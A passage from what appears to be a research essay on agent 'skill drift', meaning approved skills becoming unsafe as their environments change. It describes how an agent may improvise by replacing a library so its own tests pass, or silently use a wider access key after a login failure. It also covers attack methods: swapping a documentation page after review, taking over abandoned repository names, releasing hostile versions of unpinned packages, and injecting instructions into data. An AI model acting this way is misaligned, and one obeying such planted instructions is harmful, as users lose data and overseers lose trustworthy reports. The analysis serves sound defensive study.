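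| The exports have names that resemble build output | Yes, for the same reason | Probably not from the file names |
| An export bucket inherits the "disposable" label | Probably not | Only if the contents give it away |
| A colleague's report starts reading from a scratch bucket | Only by foreseeing this use | Only by checking who reads the bucket |
| The outside company adds a harmful step to its guide | Yes, by requiring a local copy | Perhaps, depending on how plausible the step looks |

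Even where the agent would notice, the objection doesn't justify permanent approval. An agent that inspects each bucket before deleting it checks part of A again on every run, so the run's safety depends on that check as well as on the original review.

### Responsibility and spending

If the skill had a latent defect, the blame falls mainly on the engineer who wrote it and the colleague who approved it. If its assumptions were reasonable and later failed, blame depends on who should have been monitoring them. The team that created the export buckets may never have heard of the skill, so it would be harsh to blame them for choosing a common prefix. Jiang and colleagues report that existing platforms rarely have clear ways of assigning responsibility when a third party's skill causes harm.

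Even a formal inquiry may not find one responsible party. The Ariane board noted that partners at several contractual levels had jointly decided which variables to protect. It also noted that the unit's supplier was following its specification when it made the processor shut down after an error. Anthropic says that both it and Irregular could have caught the open connection, but that it is approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible.

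Writing A down would make it easier to divide responsibility. The author could be responsible for harm that occurs while A holds, and the organisation using the skill could be responsible for keeping A true or stopping the skill when A fails. This would be fair only if the organisation could realistically check A. An author who wrote "the user must ensure that all pages are trustworthy" would just be passing the risk to the organisation.

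The dispute also affects where a company spends its money. Suppose A fails λ times a year, the skill runs n times a year, and people take an average of D years to notice a failure and stop the skill. If every run during that delay is unsafe, and D is short compared with the time between failures, the expected number of unsafe runs per year is roughly λnD. Spending on careful writing and review mostly reduces λ, and spending on monitoring reduces D.

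For example, if A fails once every two years, the skill runs weekly and people take two months to notice, the company can expect about four unsafe runs a year. Better review that reduced failures to one in eight years would cut this to about one, as would monitoring that revealed each failure within two weeks. The better investment is whichever costs less, though reviewers may find it hard to reduce λ much further for a skill that relies on many outside pages and packages. But if a single run can permanently destroy data, even two weeks is too long, and the company needs a check before each deletion.

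A company can also limit the damage without finding the fault or noticing the change. The Therac-20's interlocks protected patients from a software error that nobody had yet discovered. A storage setting that kept deleted buckets recoverable for 30 days would similarly protect the customer exports. But that setting is part of the environment too, and an administrator could switch it off to save money, much as AECL decided not to duplicate all the older interlocks. Leveson notes in *The Therac-25*, a 30-year retrospective on the accidents, that software often controls the hardware backups still in use. If a reviewer approves a skill because such a safeguard exists, the safeguard also belongs in A.

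## How ordinary change alters an unchanged skill

Changes made without harmful intent can alter what an unchanged skill does. An administrator might switch off recoverable deletion to save money, a team might store its exports under "tmp-", maintainers might publish a new release of a library, or a provider might reorganise its documentation. Changes like these can affect the skill through each of the four parts in Jiang and colleagues' definition, as well as through its permissions, the safeguards behind it and the way the host responds to errors.

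### Routes through the four parts

The applicability condition C depends on both the user's goal and the current situation, but a skill's description often covers only the goal. The description of release-cleanup, for example, covers only a user who wants to clean up after a release. That is enough while the company prepares one release at a time. But if the company later prepares two in parallel, and a user asks for the usual cleanup after finishing the first, the agent deletes "tmp-" buckets that the second still needs.

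*A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* defines a skill as having an activation condition, which determines when the skill loads, and a separate set of preconditions that the environment must meet. The SKILL.md format has an optional "compatibility" header field for stating environment requirements, but Gao and colleagues found it in only 4% of registry skills and 3% of those in developers' own repositories.

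The same step in the policy π can have a different effect than before. The third step of release-cleanup doesn't name a project, so the agent deletes buckets in whichever project is the default in its settings. When the skill is approved, the default is a test project. An administrator later makes the live project the default because most people work there, and the same command now deletes live storage. *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (2026), a study of about 138,000 skill files, lists assumptions about the local environment among the reasons public skills fail. It also warns that even a benign skill can be risky if it contains unsafe shell commands or local file paths. For example, a harmless command that empties a particular folder becomes harmful once somebody keeps something valuable there.

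The termination condition T can fail to stop the agent, or it can stop the agent too early. Under release-cleanup, the agent should stop when no "tmp-" bucket is left. If colleagues set up a test program that creates a new "tmp-" bucket every few seconds, the agent finds another one each time it checks and keeps deleting the program's output until it reaches the host's limit on steps. The agent stops too early if, for example, an administrator restricts the access key so that it lists only buckets the agent created. The list is empty, so the agent reports that the cleanup is complete. If the remaining buckets hold copies of customer records from a test, the company is now keeping data that it promised to delete.

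The interface R is text in the skill's files and stays the same, but the programs that call the skill are part of its environment and can change. An engineer might write a deployment program that calls release-cleanup by name after each release. If a colleague then moves the call to before the release finishes, to save time, the agent deletes files that the release is still copying. A direct call also skips the step where the model would have decided whether the skill applies.

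### Permissions, safeguards and improvisation

A permission error can protect data by accident. Suppose the finance team has three "tmp-" buckets in a project where the agent's key can list storage but not delete it. On every run, the agent tries to delete the buckets, gets an "access denied" error and moves on. An administrator notices the repeated errors in a log, assumes the key should allow deletion and adds that permission. On the next run, the agent deletes the buckets.

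*A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* proposes letting a skill load only if every tool it declares is permitted in the current context. This rule can stop a skill that declares a forbidden tool, but not an administrator who mistakenly widens permissions, because wider permissions make the condition easier to meet. Most skills also declare no tools. Gao and colleagues found a list of allowed tools in 15% of registry skills and 12% of repository skills.

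Safeguards can lapse even if nobody removes them. *Towards Strategy-Level RSI for Skill-Augmented Agents* (2026), a paper on how agents can learn when to reuse a skill, cites episodes from a real software agent's history in which once-relevant validators, or automatic checks, no longer run on the path the agent now takes. The paper treats these episodes as a sign that skills can become redundant or invalid as the environment changes. The company with release-cleanup could lose a check in the same way. Suppose its old deployment system refused to delete any bucket that somebody had read in the past week. The company then moves to a new system, but the rule stays in the old one, which no longer receives deletion requests.

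When a step fails, an agent may try something else instead of stopping. *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* (Dong, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that involved adding a file to a repository containing an old copy of openpyxl, a library for working with spreadsheets. The old copy didn't run because current versions of Python have moved a component it imports. An agent using one skill installed a modern openpyxl, removed the repository from the list of places where Python looks for code, and tested its work against the new copy. The work then failed the official test, which used the repository's copy. In a comparison run, the agent corrected the outdated import and passed.

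The only damage was a failed task, but the agent had replaced a broken part of its environment with one it chose itself, and its tests then couldn't reveal the problem. An agent running release-cleanup could do something similar if tmp-bucket-helper disappeared from the registry. It might write its own script that finds buckets by matching "tmp" anywhere in the name, and so delete one called "customer-tmp-restore".

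Improvisation often works, so hosts have good reason to allow it. Dong and colleagues also studied 182 cases in which a skill led to a correct result but took much more time or computation. In 22 of them, the agent had installed, configured or repaired a fragile dependency. But when agents improvise, they also take more actions that no reviewer anticipated. In *SkillShift-Bench*, agents took an average of 8.49 steps per task on unaltered websites and 11.99 after changes to execution conditions, though these counts don't show whether any of the extra steps were unsafe.

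A skill can limit improvisation by telling the agent what to do when something goes wrong. Half of the 180 skills that Gao and colleagues read contained instructions for handling failures. Among the skills whose changes the researchers examined, developers had revised these instructions in only 6% of the copied skills and 7% of the others. As a skill's environment changes, its instructions may therefore cover old errors but miss new ones.

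### Loud and silent failures

Fan and colleagues sort their eight types of drift by what changes, not by how the skill then fails. For safety, it matters whether the failure is loud (produces an error) or silent. The table's second and third columns are inferences from how such changes usually behave, not experimental findings.

| Type of drift | How it tends to fail | How a silent failure could do harm |
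|---|---|---|
| URL change: a page or service moves to another address | Loudly if the old address returns an error, silently if it redirects or shows something new | The agent follows instructions meant for another product or version |
| Version bump: a newer release replaces the one the author used | Often silently, if the skill installs the latest release | A command has a new default and acts on more files than before |
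| Configuration change: a setting gets a new name or default | Often silently, because many programs ignore settings they don't recognise | A setting that kept storage private no longer has any effect |
| API migration: a provider replaces one programming interface with another | Loudly once the old interface closes, silently while both are running | The agent saves backups to the old system, which nobody restores from |
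| Deprecation: a provider declares a feature obsolete and removes it later | Silently at first, apart from a warning, then loudly | The agent relies on a malware scanner that no longer receives updates |
| Schema change: the fields or units in a set of data change | Often silently, if the data can still be read | A "last used" field is now always empty, and a script takes this to mean "never used" and deletes everything |
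| Authentication change: a service requires a new way of logging in | Usually loudly, with a refusal | The service treats the agent as an anonymous visitor and returns only public records, and the agent deletes the others as outdated |
| Dependency update: a package that the skill relies on changes, or needs different versions of other packages | Loudly if installation fails, silently if only the results differ | A new date reader takes 3 April for 4 March, and the agent deletes files a month early |

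Fan and colleagues found real examples of the first row when they checked skills against live web pages. A link to the documentation of dbt, a data-processing tool, led to a redirect, and a link for MLflow, a machine learning tool, returned a "not found" error. An agent would notice the error but might well miss the redirect, although a redirect can also lead to the right page.

A single change can produce both kinds of failure. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (Duan, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a skill for Flask, a library for building web applications. Flask 2.3 removed an old way to specify whether an application was running in development or in live use. The skill's scripts relied on it when they set the variable FLASK_ENV and read the property app.env. Reading the missing property would normally cause an error, but setting the unused variable would not. If that variable had switched on a protection,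 the skill would have finished normally without the protection.

Whether a failure is loud also depends on the skill and the host. A loud failure becomes silent if a script suppresses the error message or an agent works around the error without telling anyone. For example, after a login failure, an agent might find a second access key with wider permissions on the same machine and use it to continue. Loud failures can also do harm. If a skill deletes an old backup before making a new one, and the provider has retired the command for making backups, the error appears after the only copy is gone.

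### How common staleness is

Fan and colleagues checked 49 real skills for drift before running SkillGuard, their monitoring tool, and found at least one confirmed drift in 22 of them (45%). They later judged the dbt and MLflow cases to be genuine drift too, which would raise the count to 24, but they kept 22 as their main result.

The 45% figure is uncertain. With only 49 skills, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 32% to 59%, even if one treats them as a random sample. Many of the skills concern programming and data tools, which change quickly. In a separate simulation of live monitoring, also with 49 skills, Fan and colleagues counted only 11 as drifted, so the result seems to depend heavily on how one counts. The 45% also describes a single point in time, so it doesn't show how fast skills drift, and it doesn't distinguish a redirected documentation link from a change that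 stops the whole skill.

Duan and colleagues studied how much of a skill can go out of date in a single software release. They selected 105 official releases from 57 public software repositories, mostly for machine learning and AI agents. For each release, two models each drafted a set of skills from the previous version, and an expert chose the better set and corrected it. The researchers then compared the resulting 1,158 skills with the official list of code changes for each release and marked every line that the changes made wrong. The median release made 92 lines obsolete, with a range of 5 to 375. They call this "silent staleness" because the skills still load with no sign that parts of them are wrong.

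These numbers don't show how often releases make skills stale, because Duan and colleagues preferred releases with changes likely to affect skills and excluded any that left the skills fully valid. The skills also described particular repositories in unusual detail, so they probably had more obsolete lines than a general guide to code review would.

A smaller experiment in the same paper helps explain why an agent may not notice stale content. On tasks from ten repositories, GPT-5.4 scored 5.88 out of 10 without help, 8.64 with access to the source code, and 8.68 with only the skills. It used less than a fifth as many tokens with the skills as with the code. That saving is a major benefit of skills, but the agent achieves it by not reading the code, where it would have found out that a skill was no longer correct.

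### How developers maintain skills

Developers do update skills, though unevenly. Gao and colleagues followed 16,244 software-engineering skills in developers' repositories over a year and found that developers updated 59% of them at least once after adding them. They updated 61% of the skills with no known source in the registry, but less than half of those copied from it. Of the 1,295 copied skills that nobody edited, 40% missed at least one later update to the original. Where developers had edited the copy and the original had also changed, 62% of the copies diverged from the original instead of taking in its changes.

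A missed update isn't necessarily drift, because developers also update skills to improve the wording or add features. Gao and colleagues read 256 edited skills without a known registry source. In 24% of them, developers had adapted the skill to new names or replacement tools, often after restructuring their own project. Only 4% had edits to keep up with new releases of outside software. Developers may notice their own changes more easily, but the study didn't test this, and fewer outside releases may have required an edit. Additions outnumbered removals by about six to one in these skills, so obsolete instructions may remain even in skills that people are actively working on.

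Out-of-date documentation is an old problem in software, but someone reading an outdated installation guide can often spot the discrepancy and work around it. An agent loads a skill to act on it, so, as Gao and colleagues put it, "stale guidance is executed rather than read". A capable model will sometimes spot the discrepancy too, but it has a reason to trust the instructions because they come from a skill. If no person checks its commands, a mistaken one can take effect within seconds.

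Handing the maintenance to agents doesn't yet solve the problem. Duan and colleagues gave six models the old skills and the full list of changes in each release, and asked them to correct whatever had become wrong. They measured each model's recall, the share of obsolete lines that it changed or removed, and its precision, the share of the lines it changed or removed that were obsolete. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, reached 69.7% on the F1 score, which combines the two, and the weakest, MiniMax-M2.5, reached 29.9%. GPT-5.4 had the highest recall, at 74.6%, but its precision was only 55.7%. MiniMax-M2.5 left more than three quarters of the obsolete lines in place.

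Finding the right files was part of the difficulty. On the 20 hardest releases, the average score rose from 32.8% to 45.0% when the researchers told the models which files were affected. Stronger models have come out since and may do better. Overlooking a line could matter for safety if it contains a dangerous command, and so could an unnecessary edit if it deletes a valid warning. The scores count every line equally, so they don't measure how dangerous the errors are.

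### From stale to unsafe

Despite its title, *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful* is mostly about tasks that fail or cost too much. Dong and colleagues ran an agent on the same task with a skill and without one, or with two similar skills. If the agent failed with one skill and succeeded in the comparison run, they attributed the failure to that skill. After removing doubtful and duplicate cases, they had 125 failures:

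| Main cause | Failures |
|---|---|
| The skill led the agent to do part of the task wrongly or leave it out | 86 |
| The agent put its work in the wrong place | 24 |
| The skill didn't fit the environment, or led the agent to change it | 13 |
| The skill's description misled the agent about when to apply it | 2 |

In five of the 13 environment cases, the skill relied on a package or other component that didn't work. In the other eight, including the openpyxl case, the agent changed its environment in a way that made its own checks no longer match the official test. The researchers kept the environment the same within each pair of runs, so none of the 13 failures can be traced to a change over time. Some of the broken packages may have worked when the author wrote the skill, but the comparison can't establish that.

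*SkillShift-Bench* changes the environment, but it measures whether agents complete their tasks and how efficiently. Other researchers measure safety without changing the environment. Mao and colleagues note that existing safety evaluations score a prompt or skill file "in place". Their own study follows saved skills into later tasks, but those skills were unsafe from the start.

*SkillHarness* (2026), a paper on safer skills for agents that operate computers, reports an experiment on WASP, a benchmark of attacks on web agents. When agents used skills learned by an existing method called ASI, their task success fell from 56.4% to 50.0%, but the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 20.0% to 67.5%. Measuring only task completion would have shown the small loss of performance and missed the much larger loss of safety. The paper also tests skills in altered environments, but for those tests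 it reports how often the skills run to completion.

The experiments in *OpenART* come closer to measuring unsafe drift, because the researchers recorded unsafe actions. But the researchers changed the agents' environments deliberately, so the results can't show how often ordinary changes have the same effect. Incident reports may not show this either, because a company that loses data through skill drift may record only a mistaken deletion, without tracing it to a change in the approved skill's environment.

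The missing figure is the share of stale skills that are unsafe. Any skill that drift has made unsafe is also stale, because some assumption behind its approval has failed. Multiplying the missing figure by the share of all skills that are stale therefore gives the share that drift has made unsafe. Suppose a company has 200 skills and 45% of them are stale, the share in Fan and colleagues' count. If 1% of the 90 stale skills are unsafe, drift has made about one skill unsafe, and if 20% are, it has made 18 unsafe. The 1% and 20% are hypothetical.

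The 45% may also be the wrong value of s here, because Fan and colleagues counted skills by whether they work. When customer exports arrive in "tmp-" buckets, every address, package and command in release-cleanup still works, so the skill would count as fresh by that measure.

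## How attackers change what a skill relies on

Accidental changes affect skills more or less at random, and many do no harm. In drift exploitation, an attacker makes a change that will turn an unmodified skill harmful. The attacker must first control something that an approved skill already relies on, such as a page of instructions, an abandoned name, a package or a data file.

### Pages of instructions

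An external instruction source is a page or file outside the skill's folder that the agent is meant to take instructions from, like the guide in the first step of release-cleanup. SKILL.md contains only the guide's address, so rewriting the guide doesn't change any file in the folder. The people who can rewrite it include the outside company's web team, anyone who has stolen one of the team's passwords, and any visitor if the page is an open wiki. None of them needs access to the company that uses the skill.

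The agent may then give the rewritten text as much weight as the skill's own instructions. Li and colleagues contrast this with database queries, where a well-written program sends the query and the user's values to the database through separate channels, so a value can't run as a command. An agent receives the skill and the fetched page as text in the same input, and the skill format doesn't mark where one ends and the other begins.

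In June 2026 the security firm AIR tried this on real users. The Hacker News, a cybersecurity news site, describes the experiment:

1. AIR wrote a skill called brand-landingpage, supposedly for building web pages with Google's design tool Stitch. The folder contained nothing harmful. One step was to install a "Stitch SDK" by following the documentation at a web address that belonged to AIR, not to Google.
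2. At first, the address led to Google's genuine documentation. Every scanner that AIR tried marked the skill as safe, including those from Cisco and NVIDIA and the ones built into skills.sh.
3. AIR submitted the skill to a public collection of 156 skills with about 36,000 stars, which are a rough sign of popularity on the code-hosting site GitHub. The collection's maintainers accepted it after a few days.
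4. AIR advertised the skill on Instagram to marketers, salespeople and designers, who installed it.
5. AIR then replaced the page behind the address. The new page instructed agents to download and run a script, which sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts, counting them by the email addresses it received. Nobody has independently confirmed the figure, and AIR had a commercial interest in the result because it was launching a managed marketplace for skills. Li and colleagues write that AIR "obtained control" of the agents. This overstates what the script did, although a script that can send an email address could usually do more, within the limits of each agent's access. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* is equally sceptical of the numbers but accepts the method, since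 the scanners did judge only the submitted files.

A careful reviewer might still have stopped this skill. The address was in plain view and its domain wasn't Google's, which Anthropic's guide for administrators recommends checking for. But a reviewer who only opened the link would have seen the real documentation, and checking the domain wouldn't have helped if AIR had broken into a page that Google owned. Because AIR planned the switch from the start, the experiment doesn't settle whether such a skill was ever safe.

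AIR's experiment exploited the risk of changing external dependencies that Anthropic warns about in its documentation. Better scanners would not have removed that risk, because the harmful page didn't exist yet when the scanners examined AIR's skill. Three weeks before AIR published its results, another security firm, Trail of Bits, used a different method to get harmful skills past several of the same scanners. It concluded that an attacker can keep adjusting a payload until a scanner passes it. A better scanner might catch more of those skills, because their packages contain the harmful material.

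AIR also scanned 142,836 published skills. Li and colleagues report that 17,822 of them, about one in eight, cite at least one external instruction source that could change, and that these skills have 6.7 million installations in total. PromptArmor, which also works in AI security, used a broader criterion in *50 percent of skills include external packages and urls*. It examined 1,046,413 skills and found that 52.1% involve an outside package or web address. The two results are compatible because many of those addresses only supply or receive data.

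Neither figure shows how many skills an attacker could realistically exploit. Only a small group of people can edit the official manual of a major programming language, and they probably protect their accounts well, but an attacker may need just one weak password to change a hobbyist's blog. A more useful count would group the skills by who can edit the pages they cite.

### Abandoned names

An attacker can sometimes take over a name that a skill relies on without breaking in, because the name is free for anyone to register. When a GitHub user changes their username, GitHub redirects the old addresses of their repositories to the new ones. But another person may be able to register the old username and create a repository with the old name, and the old address then leads to that person's files. GitHub blocks this for repositories that have passed a certain number of downloads, which leaves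 less popular ones exposed.

In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) looked for this weakness in 238,180 skills they collected around March 2026. They found 121 skills that pointed to seven repositories outsiders could take over. Skills.sh listed 77 of these skills, and another marketplace, SkillsDirectory, listed 44. Both send users to GitHub for the files instead of keeping their own copies. ClawHub, the third marketplace in the study, distributes skills itself, so it depends less on who holds a GitHub name.

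To test the weakness without exploiting it, the researchers registered the abandoned usernames and checked whether GitHub would let them reuse the repository names, but did not create the repositories. They have kept the usernames so nobody else can take them, and have reported the problem to the marketplaces.

The 121 skills make up about one in a thousand entries on the two sites, and most had few users. On skills.sh, the median affected skill had 25 downloads and the most popular had 2,032. However, Holzbauer and colleagues tested only repositories with at least five stars, because registering accounts by hand is slow. The true number of affected skills is probably higher.

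Most takeovers of skill repositories are not skill drift in the strict sense, because new users receive different files and therefore a different skill. People who installed the skill earlier keep the old files until they update. A takeover exploits drift when an unchanged skill has the agent fetch something else from the abandoned repository, such as a template or a guide. The study did not count those cases.

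After an attack, it may be hard to tell whether a user received the original skill or a replacement. The blog post *skills registry threat models* (2026) describes an installer whose lockfile, its record of what it has installed, stores a skill's name but not its content, so an investigator couldn't tell from the lockfile alone which version the user had received. The post also points out that most skill installers accept any repository address, so their security depends on how GitHub manages identities.

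A name can also be free because nobody has ever used it. Language models sometimes invent plausible package names when they write skills. Li and colleagues cite a report by the security firm Aikido on skills whose instructions called nonexistent packages, the names of which somebody later registered. While such a name is free, the step that calls the package fails with an error. Once somebody publishes a package under that name, the same step installs their code. The attacker needs only an account on a public registry, and a reviewer who saw the error might well have thought it harmless. Web domains carry a similar risk, since anyone can buy one after its owner stops paying for it.

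### Packages

If a package already exists, the attacker has to control what its maintainers publish. They might steal a maintainer's account, or they might have created the package themselves and kept it harmless until enough people used it.

In January 2026 the security firm SafeDep demonstrated how the second approach works with skills. A Python script can list the packages it needs in a comment at the top, and a tool called uv installs them when the script runs. If the list gives no version numbers, uv selects versions at that point without notifying the user. A reviewer sees a harmless script that uses a harmless package. The attacker later publishes a harmful release, and the next run can install it without any change to the skill.

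When reviewing the script, a strict reviewer could object to the missing version number but could not detect the harmful code, because nobody has published it yet. Li and colleagues call this attack "undetectable" at the time of review, which is true only of the harmful code.

A hostile package can be more dangerous than a hostile page because the model has less chance to intervene. The model has to read a page's instructions before acting on them, and it may refuse if they look suspicious. Code in a package can run as soon as a script loads it. The model sees only the script's output, which the attacker can make look normal. Making the model more capable would therefore protect users more against hostile pages than against hostile packages.

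### Data, and the confused deputy

Skills also have agents read material that isn't meant to instruct them, such as support tickets, spreadsheets and search results. An attacker can hide instructions there that the agent may follow. Li and colleagues call this indirect injection and note that the skill itself may be legitimate. The attacker often needs little access. For example, if a skill summarises the problems users report to a public software project, anyone who can file a report can write something the agent will read.

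Computer security researchers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program that someone tricks into misusing its legitimate authority. In the classic example, a compiler on a shared computer has permission to write to the folder that holds the billing records. A user without that permission asks the compiler to save its output under the name of the billing file. The compiler does so and destroys the records. The system's permission check works as designed, since the compiler is allowed to write there, but it doesn't account for who chose the file.

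Release-cleanup could fail in the same way. Suppose the engineer has added a step where the agent inspects each bucket before deleting it. A contractor can add files to the scratch buckets but can't delete any storage. The contractor leaves a note in one of them stating that a bucket called "customer-archive" belongs to the same release and is due for removal. The agent reads the note and deletes the archive. The cloud provider allows this because the agent's key permits deletion, though it would have refused the same command from the contractor. The extra step protects against innocent mistakes about what a bucket contains, but it also lets an attacker pass instructions to the agent.

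Skill drift and the confused deputy problem can occur together or separately. An agent is a confused deputy when an attacker misuses its authority, while a skill drifts when a change in its environment after approval makes it unsafe. If another team puts its exports under "tmp-", the skill drifts even though nobody is tricking the agent. If the contractor's note was already in the bucket when the skill was approved, the agent is a confused deputy, but the skill hasn't drifted because it was unsafe from the start.

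Public data is harder to classify. The project's reports may contain nothing hostile on the day of approval, but anyone can file a new one. If the environment means only the reports that exist at a given moment, the first hostile report causes drift. If it also includes who can file reports, little has changed, and the reviewer should have counted the risk of a hostile report in r(0), the risk at approval. The second reading is more useful in practice. Checking the reports every week would give little protection, since a hostile one could arrive a minute after the check. Limiting what the agent can do after reading them would help more.

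### How often agents are misled

*SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measures how often attacks of this general kind succeed. The researchers turned 47 ordinary tasks from the benchmark SkillsBench into 155 cases. In each case the user's request is harmless, but the attack is in material that the agent uses along the way, such as the skill's text, helper scripts, settings, stored memories, reference documents or packages. For every case the researchers wrote a program that searches the run's files and logs for evidence of the unsafe act, so the main results don't rely on the agent's own account of what it did.

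| Agent program | Model | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GLM-5.1 | 50.3% | 36.1% |
| Kimi Code CLI | Kimi-K2.5 | 49.7% | 31.0% |
| Gemini CLI | Gemini-3-Flash | 48.4% | 39.4% |
| Codex | GPT-5.4 | 44.5% | 38.7% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.7 | 34.2% | 20.6% |
| Codex | MiniMax-M2.7 | 33.5% | 17.4% |
| Claude Code | GLM-5.1 | 33.5% | 37.4% |
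| Claude Code | Opus-4.6 | 15.5% | 40.0% |

Attacks on GLM-5.1 succeeded half the time in Codex but only a third of the time in Claude Code, so the agent program can matter as well as the model. For MiniMax-M2.7, the program made almost no difference. Completing more tasks did not make an agent safe, since Codex with GPT-5.5 completed the most and two in five attacks on it still succeeded. All of these models have newer successors, which may resist attacks better.

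Averaged over the nine combinations, attacks that used misleading context, such as false examples or contaminated reference documents, succeeded in 58.7% of cases. Attacks through poisoned knowledge sources, packages and other supplies succeeded in 20.1%, and attacks that tampered with the software the agent runs succeeded in 19.2%. Jin and colleagues suggest that agents are more cautious about changes to what they execute than about what they read. If so, an attack as simple as rewriting a guide may be more reliable than it seems.

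These percentages don't measure how often drift exploitation succeeds, because many of the attacks change the skill's own text. Jin and colleagues group their main results by the kind of failure, not by whether the attack altered the skill or only the files around it, and a single case often alters both. They came closest to separating the two in an experiment on 60 of the cases with Codex and GPT-5.4, in which they removed the supporting files and kept whatever part of the attack the skill's text could express. Success fell markedly when the files were essential to the attack, and fell less when they only delivered or reinforced it. This suggests that altered skill text accounts for much of the attacks' success in part of the benchmark. In real use, comparing the skill with its approved version would reveal such an alteration.

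In the same 60 cases, the agent completed 50.0% of tasks in clean runs and 31.7% in attacked runs. Some attacks succeeded even when the agent completed the whole task. The user would then have received the finished work and had no obvious reason to investigate.

Two simple defences had mixed results on these cases. Adding a trusted policy file to Codex made attacks less successful, but the agent also completed fewer tasks. Guardrails for Claude Code blocked several risky actions but did not lower the attacks' overall success rate.

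### Changes in the middle of a run

The environment can also change while a skill is running. Suppose the agent inspects a bucket, finds only scratch files and asks the user for permission to delete it. Before the user replies, another team's program saves customer exports in the bucket. The user then agrees, and the agent deletes the bucket without checking it again. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. It affects ordinary programs too, but an agent may spend seconds or minutes reasoning between steps, and much longer waiting for a person.

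For accidental changes, the risk depends on the length of the gap. If changes arrive at random at an average rate μ, the chance of at least one during a gap of length w is

1 − e^(−μw).

Suppose an unexpected change affects the bucket once a month on average. If the agent waits five minutes between checking and deleting, the chance of a change in that gap is about 1 in 8,600. The chance rises to about 2% if the user approves the deletion 16 hours after the check, and to over 99% if the only check was a review six months ago. Checking again just before acting is therefore a very good defence against accidents, though some gap always remains.

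Shortening the gap between checking and acting is a weaker defence against an attacker, who can choose when to make a change. The owner of a web page can see when somebody requests it. If an agent fetches a guide once to check it and again to follow it, the owner can return different text the second time, however short the gap. To prevent this, the agent has to act on exactly what it checked, for example by saving the guide and following the saved copy. For storage, it could ask the provider to delete a bucket only if nothing in it has changed since the inspection, where the service supports such a condition.

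The AIR experiment exploited the same weakness over a much longer gap, between the scan and the agent's later visit to the page. There is less evidence about changes within a single run, and none of the nineteen threat scenarios that Li and colleagues list involves such a change. The *OpenART* experiments found a delay between reading altered material and acting unsafely, which suggests that an agent can act long after it last looked at something, but they weren't designed to measure the gap between a check and an action.

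### What real attackers have done

Li and colleagues examine seven documented incidents involving skills. By their descriptions, something outside the skill changed after review in only two, the SafeDep demonstration and the AIR experiment, and security researchers staged both.

In the largest criminal campaign on their list, attackers used skills.sh throughout July 2026 to distribute a malicious skill that stole passwords, access keys and other credentials from software developers' machines. The skill had more than 1.7 million recorded installations before the campaign was disrupted in early August. Citing a report by the security firm Zenity, Li and colleagues classify the campaign as deceptive naming, manipulated rankings and credential theft. They don't link it to any of their scenarios for content that changes after review. The attackers also published a malicious package alongside the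 skill, but nothing in this account indicates that the package was harmless at first. On this evidence, the skill was harmful from the start, so the campaign isn't an example of drift. The installation count may also be too high, because manipulating rankings usually involves automated downloads.

The campaign does show that a harmful skill can remain in use after hosting platforms remove it. The platforms took down the listings and repositories within twelve hours of hearing about them, but copies remained on other sites and on users' machines. The skill format has no way to recall an installed copy. If an attacker took over a page that a sound skill relies on, a marketplace that learned of the takeover couldn't withdraw the copies people had already installed.

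The Hacker News reports that attackers in real campaigns have for months submitted clean skills and placed the harmful part on a site that the agent visits during installation. Whether these attacks count as drift exploitation depends on when the site became harmful. If it was already harmful during review, a reviewer who followed the link could have found the problem. If the attackers changed it later, they did what AIR did. The Hacker News doesn't specify when the site became harmful.

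Criminals may have had little need to exploit drift so far, because the major marketplaces don't require reviews and an attacker can publish a malicious skill and promote it. If reviews become stricter, changing a skill's environment after it passes review will become more attractive. Some of these attacks may also have gone unnoticed, because an investigator who examines the installed skill will find clean files, and the attackers may already have restored any web page they changed.

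## Checking a skill's assumptions against the world

Inspecting a skill's files after an incident doesn't show whether its environment has changed. Detecting drift requires checking the environment itself, but no team can check every new library release and moved web page. It is more manageable to list the assumptions each skill relies on and test only those. Fan and colleagues call such a testable assumption an environment contract. Their tool, SkillGuard, extracts contracts from a skill's text, tests them, and helps repair the skill when one fails.

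### How SkillGuard works

SkillGuard processes a skill in four steps:

1. It finds mentions of the environment. A simple program searches for 15 families of text patterns, such as web addresses, version numbers, environment variables and command-line options. A language model then looks for assumptions that no pattern would match, such as the expected format of a service's reply.
2. The model labels each mention as operational or incidental. A mention is operational if the skill relies on it to run or to produce correct results. It is incidental if a change would make no difference, as with most comments, badges and examples.
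3. SkillGuard discards the incidental mentions and tests the operational ones.
4. If a test fails, a language model uses the failed contract to correct the skill.

The tool should identify each address's role before testing it, because otherwise it would raise an alarm for every dead link in a comment.

Each contract is a record with four fields: its type, its role, the value to test, and the passage in the skill that provides the evidence. With Qwen3.6-Plus, the best of the five models that Fan and colleagues tried, the median skill yielded 22 records. Suppose the engineer adds a closing note to release-cleanup: "Last tested with tmp-bucket-helper 2.3." SkillGuard might then produce these records:

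| Type | Role | Value | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| URL | Operational | GUIDE_URL | "Read the cleanup guide at GUIDE_URL" |
| Dependency | Operational | tmp-bucket-helper | "Install the package tmp-bucket-helper" |
| Configuration | Operational | tmp- | "Delete every storage bucket whose name begins with 'tmp-'" |
| Version | Incidental | 2.3 | "Last tested with tmp-bucket-helper 2.3" |

SkillGuard can test contracts against a list of known changes, each with a type, an old value, a new value and a source. It reports a violation only if the contract is operational, its type is compatible with the change's type, and its value matches the old value. It ignores differences in capitalization, punctuation and separators when comparing values. Two values match if one contains the other or if they share at least two meaningful words. In some cases, a single shared word is enough if the types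 fit.

Suppose the maintainers rename tmp-bucket-helper to bucket-tidy, and the list gives the old name as "tmp_bucket_helper". The words match despite the different separators, so SkillGuard reports a violation and points to the installation step. If the maintainers instead replace release 2.3 with 3.0, the old value matches only the engineer's note, which is incidental, so SkillGuard does not report a violation.

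That is reasonable if the only question is whether the skill works, because the installation step never depended on release 2.3. But a value that doesn't affect whether a skill works can still matter to its approval. The reviewer inspected release 2.3, and 3.0 might ignore the option for filtering buckets by name.

When SkillGuard has no list of known changes, it tests contracts against live public sources. It could request GUIDE_URL and look up tmp-bucket-helper in the package registry. No public source records what the company uses "tmp-" for, so SkillGuard would leave that contract untested.

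### Tests on known changes

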